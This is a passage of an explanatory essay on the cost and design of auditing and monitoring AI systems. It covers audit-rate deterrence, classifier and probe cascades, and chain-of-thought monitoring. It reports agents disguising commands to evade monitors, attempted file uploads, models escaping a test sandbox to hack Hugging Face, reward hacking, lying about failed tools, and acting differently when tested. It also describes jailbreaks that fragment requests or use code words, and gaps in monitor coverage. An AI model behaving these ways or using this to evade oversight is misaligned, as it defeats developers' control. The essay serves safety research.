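Before a model's release there are no users to react, so developers have to generate the failures themselves. They usually have versions of the model with less safety training, in which harmful behavior is common. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend such a version with the safer one by mixing the scores each gives to possible next tokens, then use the blends to predict how often the safer version produces harmful behavior. With the small model Qwen 3 4B, this took 30 times fewer trial runs than sampling directly from the safer version. If the same reduction held for a behavior that occurs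 once in a million runs, a test that needs 3 million runs would need only 100,000.

This work and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) both aim to predict harm before deployment, and both deal with behavior the developer has thought to look for. Sheahan's approach can find problems nobody anticipated, but only after they have reached users.

### Deterring a cheater

So far, we have assumed that the audit plan doesn't affect where the errors are. But someone who cheats on purpose can respond to the plan, which changes the problem from statistics to game theory. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections on a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, describe the same problem with a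 customs inspector and a smuggler.

A small case shows why the inspector has to be unpredictable. A smuggler can cross on either of two nights, and an inspector can search on only one of them. The inspector scores 1 for catching the smuggler, −1 for missing a crossing and 0 if the smuggler stays at home. If the inspector always searches on the same night, the smuggler can safely cross on the other. The inspector's best plan is to search on the first night with probability one third and otherwise save the search for the second.

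If a team audits 100 answers a week, starting each Monday and usually finishing by Wednesday, anyone who knows this can cheat on Thursday with little risk of being caught. The team can remove this pattern by drawing a separate random number for each answer to decide whether to audit it.

According to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, an inspector wants first to deter illegal activity and, failing that, to detect it as surely and as soon as possible. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, likewise describe the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behavior. How much auditing that takes depends on what cheating is worth. Let g be the gain from cheating without getting caught, f the penalty for getting caught, a the share of answers the team audits and d the chance that an audit of a dishonest answer exposes it. A cheater gains g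 with probability 1 − ad and loses f with probability ad. Cheating is therefore worse than honesty when

a > g / (d(g + f))

The table gives the audit rate that has to be exceeded when the gain is 1.

| Chance that an audit exposes cheating (d) | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | impossible | 20% |

With a penalty of 9 and a 5% chance of detection, the formula gives an audit rate of 200%. Even auditing every answer would catch too few cheaters to deter cheating, so a team would need a better check or a larger penalty.

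Deterring cheating can make hard questions very expensive to check. Suppose audits expose all cheating on easy questions but only 20% of it on hard ones, and a hard audit costs nine times as much. With a penalty of 9, the team has to audit five times as large a share of the hard answers, so it spends 45 times as much per hard answer as per easy one. When the goal was to estimate an error rate, by contrast, a higher price per check was a reason to check fewer hard answers.

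Audits that deter cheating also find little of it, which makes them look like a waste of money. If a manager then cuts the budget, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The team has to commit to its audit rate, even through long periods when the audits find nothing.

### Auditing the claims that pay

A team can do fewer audits if the party being checked has to make a claim first. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a borrower who knows how much a project earned and a lender who can find out only through a costly audit. If they agree in advance which reports will lead to an audit, the borrower must owe the same amount after all the other reports. Otherwise, the borrower would always make whichever of those reports required the smallest repayment. The best such contract looks like an ordinary loan, in which the borrower repays a fixed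 sum and the lender audits only if the borrower reports earning too little to pay it.

Townsend also proved that random audits can improve on this, making one side better off and neither worse off. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 40, and the borrower owes 60 but hands over everything if the project earned only 40. A borrower who earned 100 but reports 40 gains 20 if the lie goes undetected. If an audit exposes it, the lender takes the whole 100, and the borrower loses the 40 they would have kept by reporting honestly. With g = 20, f = 40 and perfect audits, the lender has to audit just over a third of the low reports instead of all of them.

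This suggests auditing the claims an AI system would benefit from making falsely. If a coding agent gets credit for reporting that a task is finished and all tests pass, the team should audit those reports more often than admissions of failure. A cascade usually does the reverse, accepting the answers that look good. That works for honest mistakes, but a generator that has learned how to pass the quick first check would get its bad answers accepted. Random oracle calls on accepted answers, like those in OMVV, partly protect against this.

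### Penalties for a trained model

These formulas apply directly to companies. A provider that replaces the promised model with a cheaper one saves money but risks losing customers or paying fines. A model has no money to lose, so the penalty has to take another form.

In reinforcement learning, where a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt, the penalty can be a lower reward. If cheating earns less on average than honest work, training should make it rarer, whether or not the model knows about the audits. The Qwen team's coding experiment supports this, since penalizing suspicious shortcuts nearly eliminated them, but its monitor read the record of every attempt. If only 10% of attempts were audited, nine out of ten dishonest attempts would still earn the full reward, and the experiment doesn't show how well a model would learn from occasional large penalties.

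Developers can set the penalty as high as they like, and a higher penalty lets them audit less often, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. In the last row of the table, a penalty of 99 makes a 20% audit rate enough. If audits also wrongly flag 2% of honest answers, the required rate rises to 33%, and an honest answer then loses 0.65 on average, about two-thirds of what successful cheating gains. AI checkers reject more correct answers on hard problems, so a model trained this way might learn to avoid hard questions.

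Training can also reduce d, because it rewards hiding the evidence as much as behaving honestly. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) warns that an AI system may shape the records it produces for an audit, such as its citations and logs, to satisfy the checker. A team that measured d before training can't assume the value still holds afterwards.

Once a model is in use, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are usually fixed. Catching a dishonest answer therefore doesn't change the model's next answer unless the developer uses the result in further training. The audit still helps the developer decide whether to withdraw the model, but it deters dishonesty only if the possibility of withdrawal affects the model's answers.

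Deterrence also fails if a model can tell when it is being checked. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the prompts in traditional evaluations may be recognizable as tests. A model could then behave well on those prompts and badly elsewhere, and the effective audit rate on its real work would be zero. Picking real conversations at random after they have ended avoids this, because the model cannot tell while answering which conversations will be audited.

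Repeated cheating is much easier to catch than a single act. If 10% of answers are audited and each audit has a 5% chance of detecting cheating, a dishonest answer has a 0.5% chance of being caught, which is far too low for a penalty of 9 to deter it. After 600 such answers, however, there is a 95% chance that at least one has been caught. If the developer then withdraws the model or the customer cancels the contract, the loss could outweigh everything the cheating gained. A model that cheated only once, on a high-stakes answer, would still have a 99.5% chance of getting away with it.

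## Monitoring every exchange in deployment

An audit of one answer in ten misses 90% of one-off acts and catches the rest only afterwards. That is too late if the answer contained usable instructions for a chemical weapon or a coding agent has already deleted a customer database. To prevent such harm, a company has to check every exchange (a message to the model and the response to it) before the response is complete. No company can pay people to do that for millions of exchanges a day, and having a second large model read everything would be expensive. Companies can instead run a very cheap check on every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to a better check.

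The average cost per exchange of such a cascade is

cost of cheap check + share escalated × cost of expensive check

Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit, the expensive check costs 50, and the cheap check escalates 5% of exchanges. The average cost per exchange is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units, compared with 50 for giving every exchange the expensive check. Escalations account for 2.5 of the 3.5 units, so halving the share escalated would save more than making the cheap check free.

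The cascade can't stop anything that the first check lets through. If the first check escalates 80% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade stops 76%. With a lower threshold, the first check might escalate 98% of harmful exchanges, and the cascade would stop 93%. Even if the lower threshold doubled the share of all exchanges escalated to 10%, the average compute per exchange would rise only to 6 units. Users wouldn't notice most of the extra escalations, because the second check would clear the harmless exchanges.

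### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic uses a cascade against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It trained models called Constitutional Classifiers to recognize requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples come from a written list of rules, the "constitution". The first version, from January 2025, had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

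*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request in innocent-looking pieces through a long text and have the model put them together. They could also have the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. These tricks make the model less capable, so attackers get worse answers. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find tricks that weaken the model even less.

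Anthropic's remedy was a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute and passes about 10% of traffic to the larger one. By the formula, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of what the larger classifier would use on all traffic. They report a bigger reduction, a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 comes from a more efficient version of the larger classifier.

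The smaller classifier made up about 77% of the cascade's computation because it had to process every exchange. To reduce this, Anthropic replaced it with a *linear probe*. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Developers find the weights by training the probe on labeled examples. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so only the multiplying and adding is extra. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

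A probe that scores a response as the model writes it is harder to train than one that scores the finished text. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with a page of harmless chemistry. Ordinary training would push the probe toward scoring that page as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give the most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe isn't penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless. They also average its scores over 16 tokens, which stops one odd word from triggering an alarm.

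On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two classifiers, because the probe's errors were more independent of the classifier's. The final system runs the probe on every exchange and averages the probe's and classifier's scores for those the probe escalates.

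Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic in December 2025, and the probe escalated about 5.5% of it. Since the probe takes almost no compute, the formula gives an average compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. That matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

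| Design | Computation, with separate classifiers as 100% | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

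These percentages are relative to other classifiers, not to the model they protect. If the separate classifiers in the table added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the January 2025 version did, the final system would add about 0.8%.

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. If the system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability. If it were as vulnerable as the separate classifiers, the chance would have been about 12%. The tests are therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic cut the computation almost thirtyfold without losing much protection, but weaker evidence that protection improved. Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected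 model. Experts outside the reward program did find attacks of this general kind on the two-classifier cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The probe also doesn't explain the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. The separate classifiers in the table refused only 0.073% of exchanges, and the two designs without a probe refused less than the final system. A rate of 0.05% is still 500 refusals per million exchanges. If ten exchanges in a million were real attempts to get help with a weapon, at least 490 of those refusals would be mistakes.

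### Finding high-stakes conversations

A conversation can need a closer look even when the user means no harm, for example if a patient is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from one layer of the open model Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, such as a complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site and an argument about where to have dinner. They tested the probes on six other data sets, including medical notes, mental-health conversations and requests to use software tools.

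The best probes ranked conversations about as well as monitors built on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. The largest monitors did better. At thresholds that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best model-based monitor caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them along with 99 low-stakes ones.

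McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first stage with a much lower threshold, because false alarms then waste only computation. The probe catches far more high-stakes conversations if it also flags 20% to 40% of the low-stakes ones. But the more compute-intensive second check would then have to run on at least a fifth of all traffic, so the cascade could reduce computation by at most a factor of five, however little the probe uses. Improving the probe's accuracy would therefore help much more than reducing its computation.

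Their own cascade escalates the conversations the probe is least certain about, rather than the most alarming ones. It picks those with scores closest to the median and averages the probe's score with a larger model's. This did better than either the probe or the larger model alone at a range of budgets. The median was a sensible dividing line in these tests because half of the conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where few are, the median conversation would be plainly harmless, so a company would have to escalate around a higher score.

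The tests were also easier than real use, since McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations with ambiguous stakes. But the probe improved significantly when they added as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where it would be used. With more examples, it outperformed the best model-based monitor that had no such training. Labeling a few dozen of its own conversations may be one of the cheapest ways for a company to reduce escalations.

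Probes can also look for misbehavior by the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and each can look reasonable on its own. Most current models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought, and a monitor can read that too. In December 2025 OpenAI published a study of how much this helps. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define *monitorability* as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behavior, such as whether it is cheating. Their score is

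share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases cleared

A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor that classifies 99% of bad sessions and 99% of good sessions correctly scores 0.98, whether one session in two is bad or one in a thousand. Accuracy and other common measures change with the proportion of bad sessions, so it is hard to use them to compare models that misbehave at different rates.

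The score is less useful for setting a budget. A monitor that flags 90% of bad sessions and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.81, and a monitor that flags 81% of bad sessions and clears every good one gets the same score. In a million sessions of which 100 are bad, the first would find 90 and raise about 100,000 false alarms, while the second would find 81 and raise no false alarms.

To measure monitorability, Guan and colleagues needed cases where they could tell what the agent had done. In some, they gave it a programming task that was impossible to complete honestly, so if its code passed the automated tests, it must have cheated. In others, they added a hint or a user's opinion to the question and checked whether the monitor could tell that the addition had changed the answer. The monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, did much better when it read only the reasoning than when it read only the actions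 and final answers. It usually did best when it read all three.

Letting a weak monitor reason for longer also raised its score when it watched a strong agent, and the score rose more steeply if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. If a company lost access to that reasoning, its monitors would be worse at any given amount of computation, and adding more would improve them less.

A company can also use more computation to make the agent easier to monitor. Longer reasoning generally gives a monitor more to examine, so the company could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can be about as capable and much easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall. Guan and colleagues call this extra computation, along with any small loss of capability, a *monitorability tax*. The tax applies to every answer, unlike the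 compute-heavy stage of a cascade. If the smaller model needed 20% more computation, the tax would be far larger than the 0.8% or so estimated above for Anthropic's final system.

Asking the agent follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies also improved monitorability in many of the tests. A company could keep the average cost low by doing this only for sessions that a cheaper check had flagged.

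These methods work poorly when an agent can misbehave without reasoning about it. In one group of tests, where tools failed or essential information was missing, an agent could claim to have done the work, and sometimes its reasoning showed no sign of the lie. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, likewise reports new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. In such cases, using more compute to read the same text may not help, and the monitor would need other evidence, such as a record of which tools worked.

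### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI began by running an expensive check on 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning setting. After each session ended, the monitor examined the agent's tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers, with serious cases reaching them within 30 minutes. It found agents disguising commands to get past other monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet.

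A company can more easily afford to monitor every session for its own staff than for the public, because there are far fewer sessions. False alarms also matter less when they don't interrupt anyone's work. But a monitor that reads finished sessions can't prevent what happened in them. If someone then starts the agent on another task, and it takes ten actions a minute, it could take 300 more in the half hour before a reviewer sees the case.

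By October, OpenAI had a cascade of checks. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The aim is for people to intervene before an incident gets worse.

With more stages, the cost formula has a term for each stage, equal to the share of sessions that reach it times its cost per session. Suppose the model-based reviewer costs 1 unit per session, the investigative agent 20, the automated investigation 200 and a human review 5,000, while the probes cost almost nothing. If 10% of sessions reach the reviewer and a tenth of the sessions at each stage go on to the next, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 unit. Human review would account for half of that cost, although only one session in 10,000 would reach it.

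*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found a number of new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July. Coverage was also uneven. METR estimated that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of traffic from agents that used OpenAI's strongest models through its programming interface, with a lot of uncertainty either way (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*).

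Gaps in coverage can matter more than the quality of the monitor. A monitor that checks 75% of traffic and catches 90% of the misbehavior in it catches 67.5% overall, if misbehavior is spread evenly. Raising its detection rate to 95% would bring that to about 71%, while checking all traffic would bring it to 90%.

Misbehavior may also be concentrated in the unmonitored part. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show what the models could do, and it says the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident. If so, it was more important for OpenAI to run its existing guardrails in more places than to improve them.

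### Do harder tasks cost more to monitor?

In cascades that check whether an answer is correct, hard questions often lead to more escalation because the first check, which uses less compute, has lower confidence on them. Safety monitors mostly respond to topic or signs of risk rather than difficulty. Anthropic's probe looks for signs of a dangerous request. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI screens public traffic for biological risks with a fast classifier that first checks only whether the topic is biology. McKenzie and colleagues look for high stakes, and OpenAI's agent monitor looks for suspicious behavior. A very hard number theory question would pass the first stage of all these systems, but a simple question about anthrax might not.

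The cost therefore depends a lot on who the users are. If Anthropic's probe escalated 40% of exchanges with a research institute's biologists instead of 5.5%, monitoring them would cost about seven times as much per exchange. The biologists' simplest questions could trigger the probe as easily as their hardest ones.

Agents usually take longer on hard tasks, which gives a monitor more to read. But monitoring takes a larger share of the total computation only if longer sessions are also more likely to be escalated.

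OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence lets models solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. Longer sessions also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each step has a 0.1% chance of raising one, a 20-step session has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 2,000-step session has an 86% chance.

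If an alarm makes a more expensive monitor read the whole session, and each step contains 1,000 tokens, that monitor reads an average of 20 tokens per step for the short sessions and 865 for the long ones. Monitoring the long sessions costs over 40 times as much per step, even though no step is harder to judge. To give long sessions the same 2% chance of a false alarm, the company would have to reduce the first monitor's false-alarm rate to about one in 100,000 steps, and with a threshold that strict, it would miss more real misbehavior.

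The company could avoid most of this increase by having the second monitor read only the step that raised the alarm and the 20 before it. That comes to about 21 tokens per step, however long the session is. But a monitor that reads only this excerpt could miss harm that an agent spreads over many steps, just as Anthropic's first classifiers missed requests that users had split into pieces. It could start with the excerpt and read the rest only if the excerpt looked bad.

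Investigating a real incident can be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyze the Hugging Face hack. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had set up. The cost was about $300 per transcript, including the analysis of the message board. Routine monitoring would cost much less per session, since METR was reconstructing what a large group of agents had done together, but a company that let agents run for days would need to budget for some investigations like this.

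Difficulty can also make monitoring easier. An agent needs to reason at length to sabotage a large program without breaking it, and that reasoning gives a monitor more evidence. Lying about a failed tool takes no planning, so simple misbehavior like this may be the hardest to detect. The existing tests provide little evidence about which effect is larger in very long sessions. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with separate classifiers, they cut every conversation to at most 20,000 tokens, which is 1% of a two-million-token agent transcript.

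## Spending on checks in training or in deployment

A developer can afford checks in training that would be far too expensive in deployment, because it pays for a training check only once, whereas monitoring adds a cost to every exchange for as long as the model is in use. Suppose experts check 100,000 training answers at $50 each, for a total of $5 million. If the trained model then gives 10 billion answers, the checks cost $0.0005 per answer. An automated check of each of those answers at $0.002 would cost $20 million, four times as much. Having the experts check all 10 billion would cost $500 billion.

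The automated check is cheaper if the model gives fewer than 2.5 billion answers. If a newer model replaces it after 1 billion, the training checks will have cost $0.005 per answer. The developer may be able to reuse the verdicts from those checks to train the next model, but they cover the old model's mistakes, and a stronger model makes subtler ones.

The two kinds of check also help users in different ways, which the sum leaves out. The automated check catches errors in answers that users would otherwise receive. The experts judge answers that no user will see, so their verdicts help users only if the model learns something that carries over to new questions. Suppose 2% of the 10 billion answers, or 200 million, would be wrong, and the automated check catches 60% of them. It prevents 120 million errors at about 17 cents each. The training checks match that price only if they reduce the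 error rate by 15%, from 2% to 1.7%. If what the model learns applies to just a few kinds of question and reduces the error rate by 3%, each prevented error costs 83 cents.

### Debate with and without people

Doubly-efficient debate, in which two models argue and a human judges one disputed step, works differently in training and in deployment. In training, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, models A and B debate repeatedly, people answer the judge's few questions, and each model learns to win. In deployment, the models still debate, but no person takes part, and the system accepts A's answer unless B points out a flaw.

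A company that drafts contracts this way might have lawyers judge 100,000 disputed clauses during training and none afterwards. It would then pay nothing for human checks on each new contract, however hard the contract was, but it would still pay for both models' computation, which rises with the length of the argument.

This works only if B has learned its job well. In training, a judge rules on B's objections and B loses if it makes a false one, but in use nobody rules on them. If contracts begin to include a kind of clause that never came up in training, B may overlook a flaw in it and raise no objection, just as it would for a sound contract, so the company couldn't tell the two apart from B's output. To notice this, the company would have to send lawyers a random sample of the contracts to which B raised no objection.

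### When mistakes can wait

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This definition excludes situations where a system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

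The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can lose, k the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to be no more than roughly

ρk√T

The average loss per decision is then ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If a wrong answer costs at most $1 and the model gives 10,000 answers before it can learn from one, the average loss is about 10 cents over 10 billion answers and about 1 cent over a trillion, ignoring constant factors. But if a wrong answer can cost $1 billion, the average loss over 10 billion answers could be up to $100 million, so the bound is too high to be useful. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simpler learning problems. Neural networks don't meet the conditions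 of those proofs, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

In a low-stakes setting, a team can check a random sample of answers and keep training the model on the verdicts. When users start asking new kinds of questions, the model will do badly for a while and then adapt. The team can also use the same sample to estimate the error rate.

The delay in correcting an error matters as much as the harm it does to each person. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline does limited damage to any one voter. But if 100,000 voters ask in the final week before the deadline and the developer retrains the model once a month, the correction comes too late for all of them.

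When a single error could be disastrous, such as a coding agent deleting a customer database, the check has to happen before the agent acts. Sometimes a team can limit the damage instead. If the team keeps a backup that the agent can't reach, the deletion might waste an hour, and checking a sample of the agent's actions may be enough.

Low stakes don't make a system safe, however. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through a thousand small changes, none of which people understand. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that checkers recognize.

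*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which neither sampling nor later correction is enough. A developer uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here a mistaken assessment could lead the developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

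### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget for training checks can buy many rough verdicts or fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared the two on yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak one 10 cents, though expert verdicts on real work can cost far more. They used a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to produce the weak labels, and trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels and then on correct ones.

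They found that the best plan depended on the budget. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because the developer could afford so few correct ones. With $256 to $512, a mixture did best. From about $1,024, the developer could afford enough correct labels to do without weak ones. The table gives the best results on three of the tests, with and without two worked examples in the model's prompt.

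| Budget | Share of labels that are weak | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

These are shares of the labels bought, not of the money spent. With a budget of $257, nine in ten labels are weak, but they use only about half of the budget. With $1,025, weak labels use about 4% of the budget, so the best plan is already very close to buying only correct labels.

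Mixing weak and correct labels works for the same reason that a checking budget should be divided so that an extra dollar brings the same benefit wherever it is spent. The first weak labels are right often enough to teach the model a lot. After enough of them, another dollar spent on weak labels adds little, and the developer gains more by spending it on correct ones.

Mallen and Belrose also tried reserving the correct labels for the questions on which the model was least certain after its first round of training. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error, and at larger budgets it made no difference. It also required pausing training to wait for labels. Adding two examples to the prompt was simpler and helped more at most budgets.

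Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 256 to 1,024 correct labels brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew but did not reliably do so for the 8B version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten labels, although other training by its developer may have made this test unusually easy for it. This supports Shlegeris's suggestion of buying fewer but more expensive labels for larger models. But the experiments measure how well labels bring out knowledge a model already has. They don't show how many labels are needed to teach a model something new, or what happens when the cheap labels are wrong in the same way on every hard question.

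### From easy questions to hard ones

Checking answers costs least when the questions are easy or a program can mark the answers. If what a model learned from these checks carried over to harder questions, its developer would hardly need experts. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether this happens. Hase and colleagues, for example, reported in 2024 that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

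Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from school testing. Under the method's assumptions, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − β))). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and one extra unit of ability raises it to 73%. Fitting this formula to the results gives an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question.

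Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups, from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. They repeated this with seven models. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. It helped less as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes made the model less accurate than it was before training. Training on only the hardest questions didn't reliably help with easy ones.

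They think earlier studies may have overestimated transfer by relying on human ideas of difficulty. The correlation between the length of an answer and how hard models found the question was 0.56 on mathematics problems but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. A set that looks easy to people may therefore contain many questions that are hard for models. But each of the ten groups had only about 75 to 1,200 questions, and no model trained on a mixture of groups, so a large and varied training set might do better.

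In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found that mixing easy problems with hard ones didn't help a small model learn to solve the hard ones. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on 256 hard mathematics problems, which it had almost never solved in 128 attempts. In another run, they added 256 easy problems, which it had solved about 30% of the time. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but ended up solving fewer of them than after training on them alone. Adding even easier problems made the result worse.

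In this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from each attempt in proportion to its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If every attempt fails, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. It still learns from easy problems, so it keeps improving where it already succeeds. Even a free and perfect check can't help with problems the model always fails, because it would correctly mark every attempt wrong.

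Qu and colleagues got around the problem by showing the model the beginning of a human-written solution. With that hint, the model sometimes reached the right answer, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the hint. The share of hard problems it could solve within eight attempts was about 13% higher than with the mixtures. For very hard problems, an expert may therefore help more by writing the start of a solution than by marking failed attempts.

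A question can also be hard to check without being hard to answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems that a program could mark. Another was trained on open-ended chat scored by a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to rate answers.

The mathematics training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat, from 4.3% to 29.9%, while the chat training raised it to 61.2%. Training with cheap checks thus produced a little under half of the gain, and another model that trained on 46 times as many checkable questions still scored only 30.3%. Chat training carried over to mathematics much better. On one set of mathematics problems, the chat-trained copy scored 79.2% and the mathematics-trained copy 79.8%, though the mathematics-trained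 copy kept a small lead on harder competition problems.

An AI judge scored the chat tests, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences, but the gap remained when Yin and colleagues used a second chat test that discounts length and formatting. The reward model also required human effort, because somebody had to collect the preferences it learned from. A developer only has to do that work once and can then use the reward model in many training runs.

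Transfer also matters for training checkers. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. The wrong programs passed at most half of their tests in the training lists, and 70% to 90% in a harder set. Reasoning before answering was especially important on the harder lists. Asking a trained checker several times and taking its most common answer brought only modest gains and couldn't make up for leaving out any main part of training.

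That favors spending on training the checker over running it more often. But Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that the most expensive training was often unnecessary. Their largest checker did about as well when it learned from a fixed set of examples instead of its own fresh attempts, and that training cost less than a fifth as much.

All these experiments had some way of scoring the harder task. Without one, Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can measure whether the training carried over. For example, a developer who wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to mark. But if the tests don't really measure honesty, good predictions are weak evidence that the model can design such experiments. The developer would need either a theory that reliably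 predicts when training carries over or a better way to judge the experiments themselves. Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing such methods on questions that experts can judge and novices can't, so that the novices' checks can be tested against the experts' verdicts.

### Checking the critiques of hard proofs

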